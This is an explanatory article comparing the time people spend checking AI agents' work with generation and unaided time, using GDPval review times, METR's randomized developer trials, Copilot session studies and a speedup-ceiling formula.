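# How long people take to check AI agents' work, compared with the time to produce it

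## What is being compared, and how it is timed

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in steps. It might read files, search the web, run code or click through a website, and it uses each result to choose the next step. A person gives it a task and gets back something that looks finished, such as a change to a program, a translated letter or a completed web form. The *checking time* is the minutes of attention someone then spends deciding whether the result is good enough to use. Many papers call this verification.

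Checking time means little unless it is compared with something else. *Generation time* is how long the agent takes to produce the output. *Unaided time* is how long a competent person would need for the same task without AI. *Repair time* is how long it takes to fix the output, prompt the agent again or start over after a checker finds a fault. It should be recorded separately from checking time, even though people often check and repair in one sitting. An *escaped error* is a fault that the checker misses and that reaches whoever uses the output.

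Much of the evidence comes from software, where checking is a formal step. Programmers who share a codebase usually propose a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits that others review before it enters the project. An agent can open one too. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at Meta, where engineers call a pull request a diff and the author attaches a summary and a test plan. The review page highlights each added and removed line and shows the test results beside them, and reviewers comment until one of them accepts or rejects the change.

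Those tests are an example of an *automated check* (or oracle), a program that accepts or rejects an output without anyone reading it. A test suite runs the code and compares the results with expected ones, a type checker looks for operations applied to the wrong kind of data, and a proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that human checking grows in step with the size of the output, but says this assumption fails for work a machine can check. Even when an output passes, someone still has to judge whether the tests covered what mattered, and that time counts as checking time. A person checking what an agent did on a website may have to rely on the *trace*, the record of the agent's actions, stated reasons and screenshots.

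### Two analysts and one brief

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish a fast check from an incomplete one. Two analysts each have to produce a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get a draft from the same model. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes.

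The second analyst takes 28 minutes less, but the brief still contains two wrong figures. Whoever finds them will spend time tracing them, correcting them and perhaps undoing a decision based on them, and none of that time is counted as part of the analyst's work. Lijo calls this way of counting the stopwatch view. In the ledger view, time saved is the difference between two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the result.

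A six-minute check can result from good design as well as from haste. If every figure in the draft linked to the exact line of the filing, an analyst might compare them all in a few minutes and miss nothing. Only a count of the errors that got through can distinguish this from a hasty check that took the same time. Lijo therefore asks for an independent audit of the finished briefs by someone who does not know which ones involved AI. The audit has to cover the handmade briefs too, since people also copy figures wrongly without AI. Lijo uses a model from search theory to address how long a careful analyst *should* look.

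### Three comparisons

Lijo gives only the totals for the two analysts. The table splits those totals into invented parts and adds an invented harder brief. In the harder brief, the companies report in different currencies and have restated earlier results, so the analyst must rebuild most figures to check them. The analyst waits while the agent works, so waiting time equals generation time. Both careful checks catch every error.

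| Minutes | Careful analyst | Quick analyst | Harder brief, careful analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Waiting for the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 25 | 3 | 60 |
| Repairing | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Whole assisted workflow | 34 | 6 | 90 |
| Unaided time | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Checking ÷ generation | 25 | 3 | 60 |
| Checking ÷ unaided time | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Assisted ÷ unaided workflow | 0.38 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
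| Wrong figures delivered | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Dividing checking time by generation time gives the most striking numbers, but they are the least useful because they don't show whether the agent saves time. On the harder brief, the person spends sixty minutes checking for each minute the agent spends writing, and the whole job takes exactly as long as it would have taken by hand. On the ordinary brief, the careful analyst's ratio is also high, at 25 to 1, but the analyst saves 56 minutes. The ratio also depends on the model's speed. If an agent wrote the ordinary brief in six seconds, the ratio would rise from 25 to 250, but the analyst would save less than one additional minute. The ratio does describe how unread work piles up when agents produce drafts far faster than people can read them.

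The *checking ratio* is checking time divided by the time the work takes a person unaided. A ratio near 0 means checking takes little time by comparison, and a ratio near 1 means it takes about as long as doing the work. Both times are human time, so a faster model does not inflate the ratio. The ratio leaves out time spent specifying the task and repairing the output. On the harder brief, the ratio is 0.67, which suggests a modest gain, but there is no gain once specifying and repair are included.

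Whether the tool saved time depends on how long the whole workflow takes with and without it, counting everyone's time. If the analyst passes the brief on unread and a manager spends half an hour on it, the work has shifted from the analyst to the manager. For a pull request, the total includes the reviewers' time as well as the author's.

With more than one task, the result also depends on how the times are averaged. Suppose AI turns a 10-minute task into 20 minutes and a 100-minute task into 60. The average of the two ratios (2.0 and 0.6) is 1.3, so AI appears to make work take 30% longer. But total time falls from 110 minutes to 80, a saving of 27%. Lijo prefers to compare totals, which shows how many hours a team gets back. Both methods are arithmetically sound, and a headline speedup could come from either if the method isn't stated.

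### The speedup ceiling

Some of the assisted workflow remains however good the draft is. Write H for the unaided time, P for the time spent specifying the task, L for the time spent waiting and V for the checking time. The assisted workflow takes P + L + V plus whatever repair the draft needs. Repair time cannot fall below zero, so the total is never less than P + L + V, and the speedup can never exceed

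H / (P + L + V).

This is the *speedup ceiling*, and it applies wherever someone checks every output. For the careful analyst it is 90 / (2 + 1 + 25), or about 3.2. The analyst's actual speedup is 90 / 34, or about 2.6, because two figures needed fixing. A model that never made a mistake would raise the speedup to 3.2 but no higher, as long as the analyst kept checking in the same way.

An agent that answered instantly would raise the ceiling only to 3.3 (90 / 27), while halving the check to 12.5 minutes would raise it to 5.8.

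Both Lijo and Liang point out that this is Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job can run *N* times faster, the speedup of the whole job is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*), which never passes 1 / (1 − *p*) however large *N* grows. Here the analyst spends 27 minutes specifying and checking, which is 30% of the original 90 minutes. The agent does the other 63 minutes of work in one minute, so *p* is 0.7, *N* is 63, and the formula gives the same 3.2. Lijo's paper is a single-author preprint written with substantial help from an AI model, but that matters less here because the bound rests on one line of algebra rather than on data.

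The ceiling is informative when V comes from checks known to catch most faults. Using the quick analyst's three minutes as V raises the ceiling to 15, but that figure describes how fast one can hand over a brief with two errors in it. A study that reports V without counting the errors its checkers missed cannot show that their checks caught most faults.

### How researchers time a check

No instrument records attention directly, and each of the usual substitutes goes wrong in its own way.

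Review latency, the elapsed time between two events in a review, is the easiest measure to collect because project-hosting sites timestamp everything. Its definition varies. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists several versions in use: from the opening of a pull request to its closing, from the assignment of a reviewer to the completed review, and from the first edit on a branch to the merge. All of them include nights, weekends and time in a queue. For this reason, Meta keeps two separate measures. As Rigby and colleagues define them, TimeInReview is how long a change is waiting for review or under review, excluding the time its author spends reworking it, and TimeSpent is how long reviewers have the review page in front of them. A reviewer who opens the request a day sooner shortens TimeInReview but does not change TimeSpent.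 Meta watches for falls in TimeSpent as a sign of "rubberstamping", or approving a change after too short a look.

The gap between latency and attention can be very large. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, told participants to log 20 minutes if they waited three days (4,320 minutes) for a review and then spent 20 minutes making changes. Those 20 minutes are the developer's repair time, and neither figure measures how long the reviewer spent.

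Timing reviewers directly in a controlled setting excludes the time that work spends waiting for review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) timed each review from when the participant opened the pull request to when they finished, excluding breaks. It also timed how long the reviewer took to correctly identify each defect in a comment, a measure that a hasty reviewer cannot improve by stopping early. However, people who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual, and observing them is slow and expensive, so samples stay small.

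Screen recordings let people work at their own desks while someone labels the footage afterwards. The METR study used separate labels for waiting on the AI, reading its output and cleaning up accepted code, which roughly matches the split between waiting, checking and repair. Its sample was biased, as the appendix notes, because labellers took the shorter recordings first and developers often did not record small changes made after a review. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked programmers to label their own sessions within minutes of finishing, which gets closer to what they were thinking than an outsider's guess. But each stretch of video still got only one label, even when it mixed activities. If someone checked a suggestion and then typed new code in the same stretch, all of it counted as writing, including the time spent checking.

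Software logs can cover thousands of people, but they record only clicks. Mozannar and colleagues studied the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code while the programmer typed. The obvious measure from the logs was the time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it. But programmers often accepted first and checked later. One reason was that accepted code appears in colour and is easier to read. Labelling what programmers were actually doing nearly doubled the estimate of how much time they spent dealing with suggestions. That version of Copilot is long out of date, but the same problem arises whenever people accept work before reading it.

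Gaps in a log are even harder to interpret. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) ask whether a doctor whose hospital software records nothing for three minutes is reading a note or out of the room. Researchers deal with this by setting a cutoff. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counted gaps of up to five minutes as use. That rule would count all four minutes an analyst spends studying a table in a filing, while a rule that stops the clock after thirty seconds would miss most of them. Because careful reading leaves long gaps, a short cutoff most undercounts the time of people who check carefully.

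Logs of conversations with agents have a version of the same fault. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates human time by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, and counts a window once even if several agents were running. Suppose the careful analyst writes the request in the first window, reads silently until minute 28, then asks for two corrections and types nothing more. This method would record 20 minutes, although the analyst spent 34. The quick analyst, who types one request and spends 6 minutes, would be recorded as spending 10. The ratio between them would fall from nearly six to one to two to one. METR applies the method to whole working days, where such errors may partly cancel, but it is a poor way to time a single check.

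Surveys are a cheap alternative, but they have their own biases. Rule and colleagues name two: the tendency to agree with the question and the wish to look good. Few people will report that they approved a document after a glance. Asking how much faster AI made the work is worse than asking how many minutes it took, because respondents have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. Some of its participants had trouble even reporting minutes, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Such multitasking also makes waiting time harder to measure. Twenty minutes of generation takes up twenty minutes of a person's time only if they sit and watch, and when several agents run at once, adding up the time for each task counts the same minutes more than once.

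Unaided time is also hard to measure, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers can randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the average times, but otherwise they have to estimate. METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, and on average its estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones. A threefold error in either direction would put the 90-minute brief between 30 minutes and four and a half hours, and the careful analyst's ceiling between 1.1 and 9.6, even if someone had timed the check exactly.

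## Professional deliverables: the GDPval review times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports both unaided time and review time, the two numbers needed for a checking ratio, across a wide range of office work. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. The researchers chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations that earn the most in total and do most of their work on a computer. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck, engineering drawing or video.

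Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on real work, and each task went through about five rounds of human review. The times below come from a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI released publicly. For each task, expert graders from the same occupation looked at the request and reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and justified the ranking in writing. A model's *win rate* is how often graders rated its work above the human expert's.

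Whoever submitted a task reported how long it takes in practice without AI, and other people in the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. These unaided times average 404 minutes, or about six and three-quarter hours. Monitoring software recorded how long graders spent on review, counting only the first time each grader worked on a given question. Review time averages 109 minutes, so the checking ratio (review time divided by unaided time) is 0.27. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, took about 4.5 minutes per draft.

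### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times faster

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed that frontier models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts" (quoted in Lijo). The speed figure is expert time divided by generation time, which comes to about 90 for GPT-5. The GDPval paper calls this the naive ratio, and it includes no time for anyone to read the draft.

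The paper also works out the time for an expert who reviews the draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough. Write M for the model's time, R for review time, H for the expert's unaided time and w for the win rate, which stands in for the chance that the expert accepts the draft. One try then takes, on average,

M + R + (1 − w)H.

GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speedup is 404 / 360, or 1.12. The expert saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours.

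The expert could instead ask for a new draft after each failure. Every attempt costs M + R. The chance of needing a second attempt is 1 − w, the chance of needing a third is (1 − w)², and so on. If the expert keeps going until a draft succeeds, the series adds up to

(M + R) / w,

which is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. An expert who gave up after two failed drafts and did the work by hand would get 1.21.

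Patwardhan and colleagues report these results for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Naive ratio | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The naive ratio ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o produced drafts more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but an expert using GPT-4o would have finished later than one working without it.

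The formula also implies that trying a model saves time on average only if w is above (M + R) / H, because an attempt takes M + R minutes and saves H minutes with probability w. At GPT-5's speed this threshold is 28%, barely more than the checking ratio, because the model takes so little time. The win rate of o4-mini is just above the threshold. GPT-4o's is far below it, so each further attempt with GPT-4o adds to the expert's total time on average.

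### Grading time as a stand-in for checking time

A grader's 109 minutes probably overstate how long a user would need to read one draft. The grader is new to the task, reviews at least two deliverables and writes a justification, whereas a user who set the task already knows what it requires and has only one draft to read. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that review would get quicker as the professional grew more comfortable with the task. If a user needed half the 109 minutes, GPT-5's speedup would be 1.32 with one try and 2.67 with repeated tries.

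But ranking two deliverables is easier than approving one for use. A grader can reject a slide deck because half the text runs off the page, or prefer one budget because the other ignores the instructions, without tracing any of the figures. Someone who has to send the budget to a client needs to check the figures too. Checking a long spreadsheet with many source files well enough to satisfy its eventual user might take longer than 109 minutes.

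The formulas assume that review always reaches the right verdict. GDPval doesn't count the errors graders missed, so it can't test this directly, but its graders often disagreed even after long reviews. Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement, compared with 50% if they had picked winners by coin toss. OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, and they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of those ratings. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders also judged style and layout.

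In the same exercise, about 29% of ratings for the losing GPT-5 deliverables were bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. The paper's speedup estimates cover only time. They leave out the consequences of such mistakes getting through review, and how many do is unknown.

### What a failed draft costs

The other large assumption is that an expert who rejects a draft starts from scratch. This often seems too pessimistic, since the most common verdict on a losing GPT-5 deliverable in the re-rating was "acceptable but subpar". An expert could presumably improve many of these in less than 404 minutes.

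Lijo replaces the assumption with bounds. If repairing a failed draft costs anything from nothing to a full redo, the one-try speedup lies between

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12 and 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56.

The upper figure is the maximum speedup for this workflow, and even a model that produced its output instantly would raise it only to about 3.7. GDPval's published estimates are near the bottom of the range because they assume that a person redoes the task when the model's output is inadequate.

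The severity ratings allow a rough guess at a case in between. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest as they are, at most 18% of drafts would need redoing (0.29 × 0.61), and the speedup would be about 2.2. Part of that gain would come from accepting lower quality, because the expert would still hand over many drafts that graders considered worse than a human's work.

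The lower bound is less secure than it looks. All the speedups in the table can be reproduced from average times and win rates alone, which amounts to assuming that every failed task takes the average 404 minutes to redo. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks an expert has to redo are longer than average. If they averaged 476 minutes, only 18% above the overall mean, the 44 minutes saved with one try would disappear.

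These formulas also don't count the time spent writing the request. GDPval's prompts explain the task fully, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts for an earlier version of the tasks to 42% of their length. If a user had to spend an extra 30 minutes explaining what a colleague would already know, the one-try speedup would fall from 1.12 to 1.04.

The comparison understates the model's speedup because it counts no time for reviewing human work, although organisations often review that too. If every deliverable got a 109-minute review, including those the expert redid by hand, the one-try speedup would rise to 1.20.

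### A 2026 model and a second set of times

Win rates have risen since GPT-5, but few published results for newer models can be used in the formula. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, but its scores are Elo ratings, which compare models with one another and don't measure win rates against human experts.

For *Joules-to-GDP*, a paper mainly about energy, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five models with publicly available weights on the same 220 tasks. The most successful, GLM 5.2, won or tied against the unaided expert's deliverable on 58% of tasks, an average of the rates they list for each occupation. This measure is more generous than GPT-5's 39%, which excludes ties, but accepting a draft as good as an expert's seems reasonable. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the deliverables, and its decisions matched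 human experts' in 23 of 32 comparisons.

The next table applies OpenAI's formulas to that 58%, to an invented win rate of 80%, and to a perfect model. The speedups are calculated, not measured, with H kept at 404 minutes and M at 4.5. The last two columns halve the review time.

| Win rate | One try, R = 109 | Repeated tries, R = 109 | One try, R = 54.5 | Repeated tries, R = 54.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
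| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.32× | 2.67× |
| 58% (GLM 5.2) | 1.43× | 2.06× | 1.77× | 3.97× |
| 80% (invented) | 2.08× | 2.85× | 2.89× | 5.48× |
| 100% (perfect) | 3.56× | 3.56× | 6.85× | 6.85× |

Better drafts raise the speedup considerably, but with the longer review time it can't exceed 3.56 at any win rate. Halving the review time nearly doubles that limit. GLM 5.2 averaged about 23 minutes per task in Zeinali and colleagues' setup, which weights occupations by their share of the economy. If the expert waited for it to finish, the one-try speedup would be 1.34 instead of 1.43, and the limit would drop to about 3.1.

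The repeated-tries columns are probably too optimistic. They are calculated as if each new draft had the same chance of success, even after earlier drafts have failed on the same task. Zeinali and colleagues compared two independent GLM 5.2 runs per task, and the outcome (either a win or tie, or a loss) was the same both times on 171 of the 220 tasks. With a 58% success rate and no link between runs, one would expect about 113, so the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If both runs succeeded equally often overall, the second succeeded on only about 27% of the tasks where the first had failed. That is just under the 28% at which another attempt saves as much time as its review takes. The figure applies to someone who reruns the model without feedback. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, a real user would do better by telling the model what was wrong.

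*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports an experiment in which workers used AI models and earned a bonus when expert graders rated their work highly. Each year of progress in the models cut the measured time per task by about 8%. This is much smaller than the 21% cut in expected time calculated with GDPval's one-try formula when the win rate rises from 39% to 58%, though the two figures come from different tasks and different ways of working.

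*Joules-to-GDP* also casts doubt on the 404 minutes. The unaided expert times that Zeinali and colleagues use for the 220 tasks have a median of 2.34 hours, while GDPval's own summary of the gold subset gives a median of 5 hours, about twice as long. If the 404-minute average were also twice the true figure, an expert would need 202 minutes unaided and 237 minutes with one try at GPT-5. The 109 minutes of review would not change, because software recorded them. The 404 minutes could also be too low. The GDPval summary gives a mean of 9.49 hours, and with that figure the one-try speedup would be 1.24. Whether GPT-5 saved time in this workflow depends on which of these unaided times is closest to the truth.

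### Differences between occupations

The GDPval paper reports win rates by occupation but gives review time only as a single average, so the 27% ratio cannot be assumed to hold for each occupation. A quarter of the gold-subset tasks take an expert less than 2.4 hours, and a 109-minute review would take at least three-quarters as long as doing one of those tasks.

Zeinali and colleagues' times vary widely by occupation. Among tasks on which GLM 5.2 matched the expert, unaided experts took an average of 1.31 hours on legal tasks and 9.04 hours on production supervisors' tasks. With a 109-minute review, checking the legal work would take longer than doing it, while checking the production supervisors' work would take 20% of the time needed to do it. Reviewers presumably spend less time on short documents, but there is no reason to expect review time to shrink in proportion, since a lawyer may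 need to read a two-page memo closely and look up each authority it relies on.

### Experts who worked with AI

GDPval's formulas describe a person who hands over a task, waits and judges the result. *Joules-to-GDP* also includes records of experts who worked alongside a model. Each task has two human deliverables, one from an expert working alone and one from an expert using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a web chat. The time recorded for the assisted expert covers setting up the task, writing prompts, and waiting for, reviewing and correcting the answers.

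Under the paper's weighting, experts using AI took about 23% less time on average, a speedup of about 1.3 times. The uncertainty is large. On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert's work, the average saving was also 23%, with a 95% interval from 5% more time to 46% less. Different people worked with and without AI, so differences in skill or speed could explain some of the gap.

The quality comparison is some evidence that the assisted experts were not just skipping the checks. GLM 5.2 matched or beat their deliverables about half as often as it did those of experts working alone. By the Gemini judge's ratings, the assisted work was therefore better, and it was also quicker to produce. But the ratings measure relative quality, and a polished deliverable can still contain a wrong figure.

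These records could give a more realistic checking time than GDPval's graders do. The assisted sessions have full transcripts, with the expert's active and waiting time for each turn, and the unaided records list verification as a separate stage. The paper reports only totals, which combine the time spent checking with the time spent prompting and correcting.

Zeinali and colleagues report that GLM 5.2, working on its own, saves an average of 1.64 hours of expert time per task. This figure excludes human review, which they list as something that studies of real deployments could estimate. GDPval's average review takes 1.82 hours, slightly more than the saving. The two averages use different weights and different expert times, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the net loss. Even so, a review of roughly that length would take up most of the time the model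 appears to save.

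## Experienced developers working in their own code

Programmers often work with an AI and write part of the code themselves, whereas GDPval's formulas assume they hand over the whole task. METR timed this way of working in a randomized trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

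Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent before submitting a pull request and the time they spent changing it after review. The total therefore includes their own checking and repair, but not the time colleagues spent reviewing.

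Tasks took the developers 19% longer when METR allowed them to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They were free to work without AI, so anyone who had noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it.

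### Where the time went

METR paid people to label what developers were doing in 128 screen recordings totaling 143 hours. It then dropped recordings with broken video, forbidden AI use or a length that differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, and the shares of time below come from the 44 in which developers were allowed to use AI. METR shows the shares for prompting and coding in a chart, but in the text it reports only whether they rose or fell.

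| Activity | Share of time when AI was allowed | Type of time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing AI output | About 9%, including cleaning up | Checking |
| Cleaning up accepted AI code | Included in the 9% | Repair |
| Waiting for AI output | About 4% | Waiting |
| Prompting | Higher than without AI | Specifying, or repair after a failed attempt |
| Writing code | Lower than without AI | Doing the work |

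Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up account for 9% of the 119 minutes, or just under 11. If they took no time, the task would still take 108 minutes. Removing the waiting as well would bring it down to about 104. On these figures, checking contributed to the slowdown but can't explain all of it, even if all 11 minutes were checking rather than repair.

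The calculation depends on the 19% slowdown, which is an uncertain estimate. If the true slowdown were 2%, the bottom of METR's interval, removing the time spent reviewing and cleaning up would turn it into a saving of about 7%. The recordings also cover only a third of the tasks on which developers could use AI, and shorter tasks are overrepresented.

The 9% could understate checking, because some checking looks like other work on a screen. Running the AI's code to see whether it worked was also testing, and rereading it an hour after accepting it may have looked like reading existing code. But these activities are unlikely to explain the extra minutes. According to *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article on the trial in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, developers using AI spent less time on research, testing and coding. Prompting, waiting, reviewing and overhead in the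 code editor took more time than the developers saved.

Eleven minutes of reviewing and cleaning up on a 100-minute task is a checking ratio of at most 0.11, compared with 0.27 in GDPval. Yet METR's developers lost time, while GPT-5 came out slightly ahead in GDPval's formula. METR's ratio is low partly because it divides checking time by the unaided time for the whole task, although the AI wrote only some of the code. If the AI had done work that would take a developer 30 of the 100 minutes, the ratio for that part would be about 0.36.

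Developers using Cursor also spent time reviewing code they didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and reading the rest was useful only if it helped them write a better prompt. One developer spent at least an hour using the AI on a single task before reverting everything and doing the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. In METR's early tests on some of the same projects, autonomous agents often got the core function right but omitted documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules, which may explain why developers had to change the code. METR later studied the same problem in patches that pass their tests.

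METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge of the project. Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, warns against picking whichever factor resonates and treating it as the whole explanation. He guesses that many factors contributed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

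### An earlier measurement with Copilot

Checking took up a much larger share of the work in the Copilot sessions that Mozannar and colleagues recorded in 2022. Their 21 programmers worked on short set tasks, such as training a model on a given dataset or adding a function to an existing class, and took about 12 minutes on average. They spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, the figure most comparable to METR's 9% for reviewing and cleaning up.

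The difference probably has more to do with the tool and the tasks than with how carefully people checked. Copilot offered a suggestion whenever the programmer paused. It showed 1,024 suggestions across the 21 sessions, or about four a minute, and the programmers accepted 34%. Much of their checking was therefore a quick decision about code they had not asked for. METR's developers worked on much longer tasks, with more time for reading, testing and managing their changes. Mozannar's programmers also labelled their own sessions, which METR's developers did not do.

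When programmers accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, they took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept it after it appeared. The average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. They checked immediately after accepting in only about half of the cases, and the study did not track whether the rest contained faults that nobody found.

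The study also can't show whether Copilot saved time, because nobody did the tasks without Copilot. Seventeen of the 21 programmers agreed that they had finished faster, but METR's developers believed this too and were wrong. Programmers can spend a large share of their time checking and still save a lot of time overall. In a GitHub experiment that Mozannar and colleagues cite, programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time than those without it. They started from scratch and had automatic tests to show whether the server worked, while METR's developers had to fit each change into a project that other people would maintain.

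### Two averages, and the work sent back

In October 2026, Lijo reran METR's analysis on its public data and got the same 19%. When he used the same 246 tasks to answer a slightly different question, he got 24%.

METR's 19% is the typical proportional change in the time a task took, because its method compares the logarithms of completion times. The 24% is the change in total hours. Both figures correct for a difference in difficulty, since the tasks on which METR allowed AI happened to be a little harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without that correction, total hours rose by 34%. Lijo attributes the gap between 19% and 24% to times varying more when developers could use AI, because very long tasks raise a total more than they raise an average of logarithms.

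Both figures are uncertain because there were only 16 developers. Lijo used a method designed for small numbers of participants, and his interval for the 19% runs from just below zero to 42%. The share of tasks on which AI saved time is even less certain. It could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, because each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI.

The trial did not count the errors that got past developers' own checks. The closest measure is the time developers spent on a pull request after a colleague had reviewed it, which mostly went to fixing things they had missed or left unfinished. Lijo reports 14.9 minutes with AI allowed and 9.7 without, for the 230 tasks where developers recorded this time. The 5.2-minute difference is not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. If the difference is real, developers missed somewhat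 more faults in their own checks when they used AI. The extra time would still explain only a small part of the slowdown, because tasks took two hours on average.

These minutes also don't measure faults that the reviewer missed. METR judged the pull requests in both groups to be of similar quality and describes the projects' review standards as very high, so faults in the merged code may well have been rare.

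### Why familiarity limits the gain

Someone who knows a codebase well should be able to check a change to it quickly, because they know which parts of the program depend on the changed code and notice when the change is in the wrong place. But the same knowledge lets them write the change quickly themselves, so familiarity reduces both the checking time and the unaided time it is compared with.

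The table uses invented figures for one change. It applies the speedup ceiling and GDPval's one-try formula, with both people accepting the draft 44% of the time. The 44% is Cursor's acceptance rate, used here for illustration because it was measured on single outputs, not whole tasks.

| | Maintainer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | 30 min | 180 min |
| Specifying and waiting | 7 min | 12 min |
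| Checking | 8 min | 40 min |
| Checking ratio | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Speedup ceiling | 2.0× | 3.5× |
| Acceptance rate needed to break even | 50% | 29% |
| Expected time at 44% acceptance | 32 min | 153 min |

The maintainer checks the draft five times as fast as the newcomer but still loses about two minutes on average by using it, while the newcomer saves 27. Even a perfect draft would save the maintainer only 15 minutes. The maintainer can also tolerate fewer failed drafts, because one wasted attempt takes half as long as doing the whole job.

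METR's data also support this, although the evidence is moderate. For tasks in the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with that type of work beforehand. They slowed down more on familiar tasks and on those they expected to need little documentation for. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change) estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" on specialised code that a developer maintains personally. The developers could also predict to some extent where AI would help. They did not slow down on tasks where they had forecast time savings of at least a third.

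The trial did not compare how long people took to check familiar and unfamiliar code, so it is an inference that familiar code is faster to check. The newcomer's saving also depends on whether a 40-minute check by a newcomer catches as much as an 8-minute check by the maintainer, which METR did not measure. One developer described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model had no access to this information, and a newcomer might not have it either. If the AI deleted the line, a newcomer could read the whole change carefully and still approve a mistake that a maintainer would see.

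Maintainers also lose time when knowledge about their code isn't written down. Explaining an unusual case in the prompt adds to the time spent specifying the task, and leaving it out makes a faulty draft more likely. On a 30-minute task, a few minutes of explanation can use up much of the time the agent might save.

### What changed by 2026

The 19% figure applies to tools that developers used between February and June 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that could take on more of a task. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when allowed to use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

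Both intervals include zero change, but METR is more concerned about which developers and tasks the experiment left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

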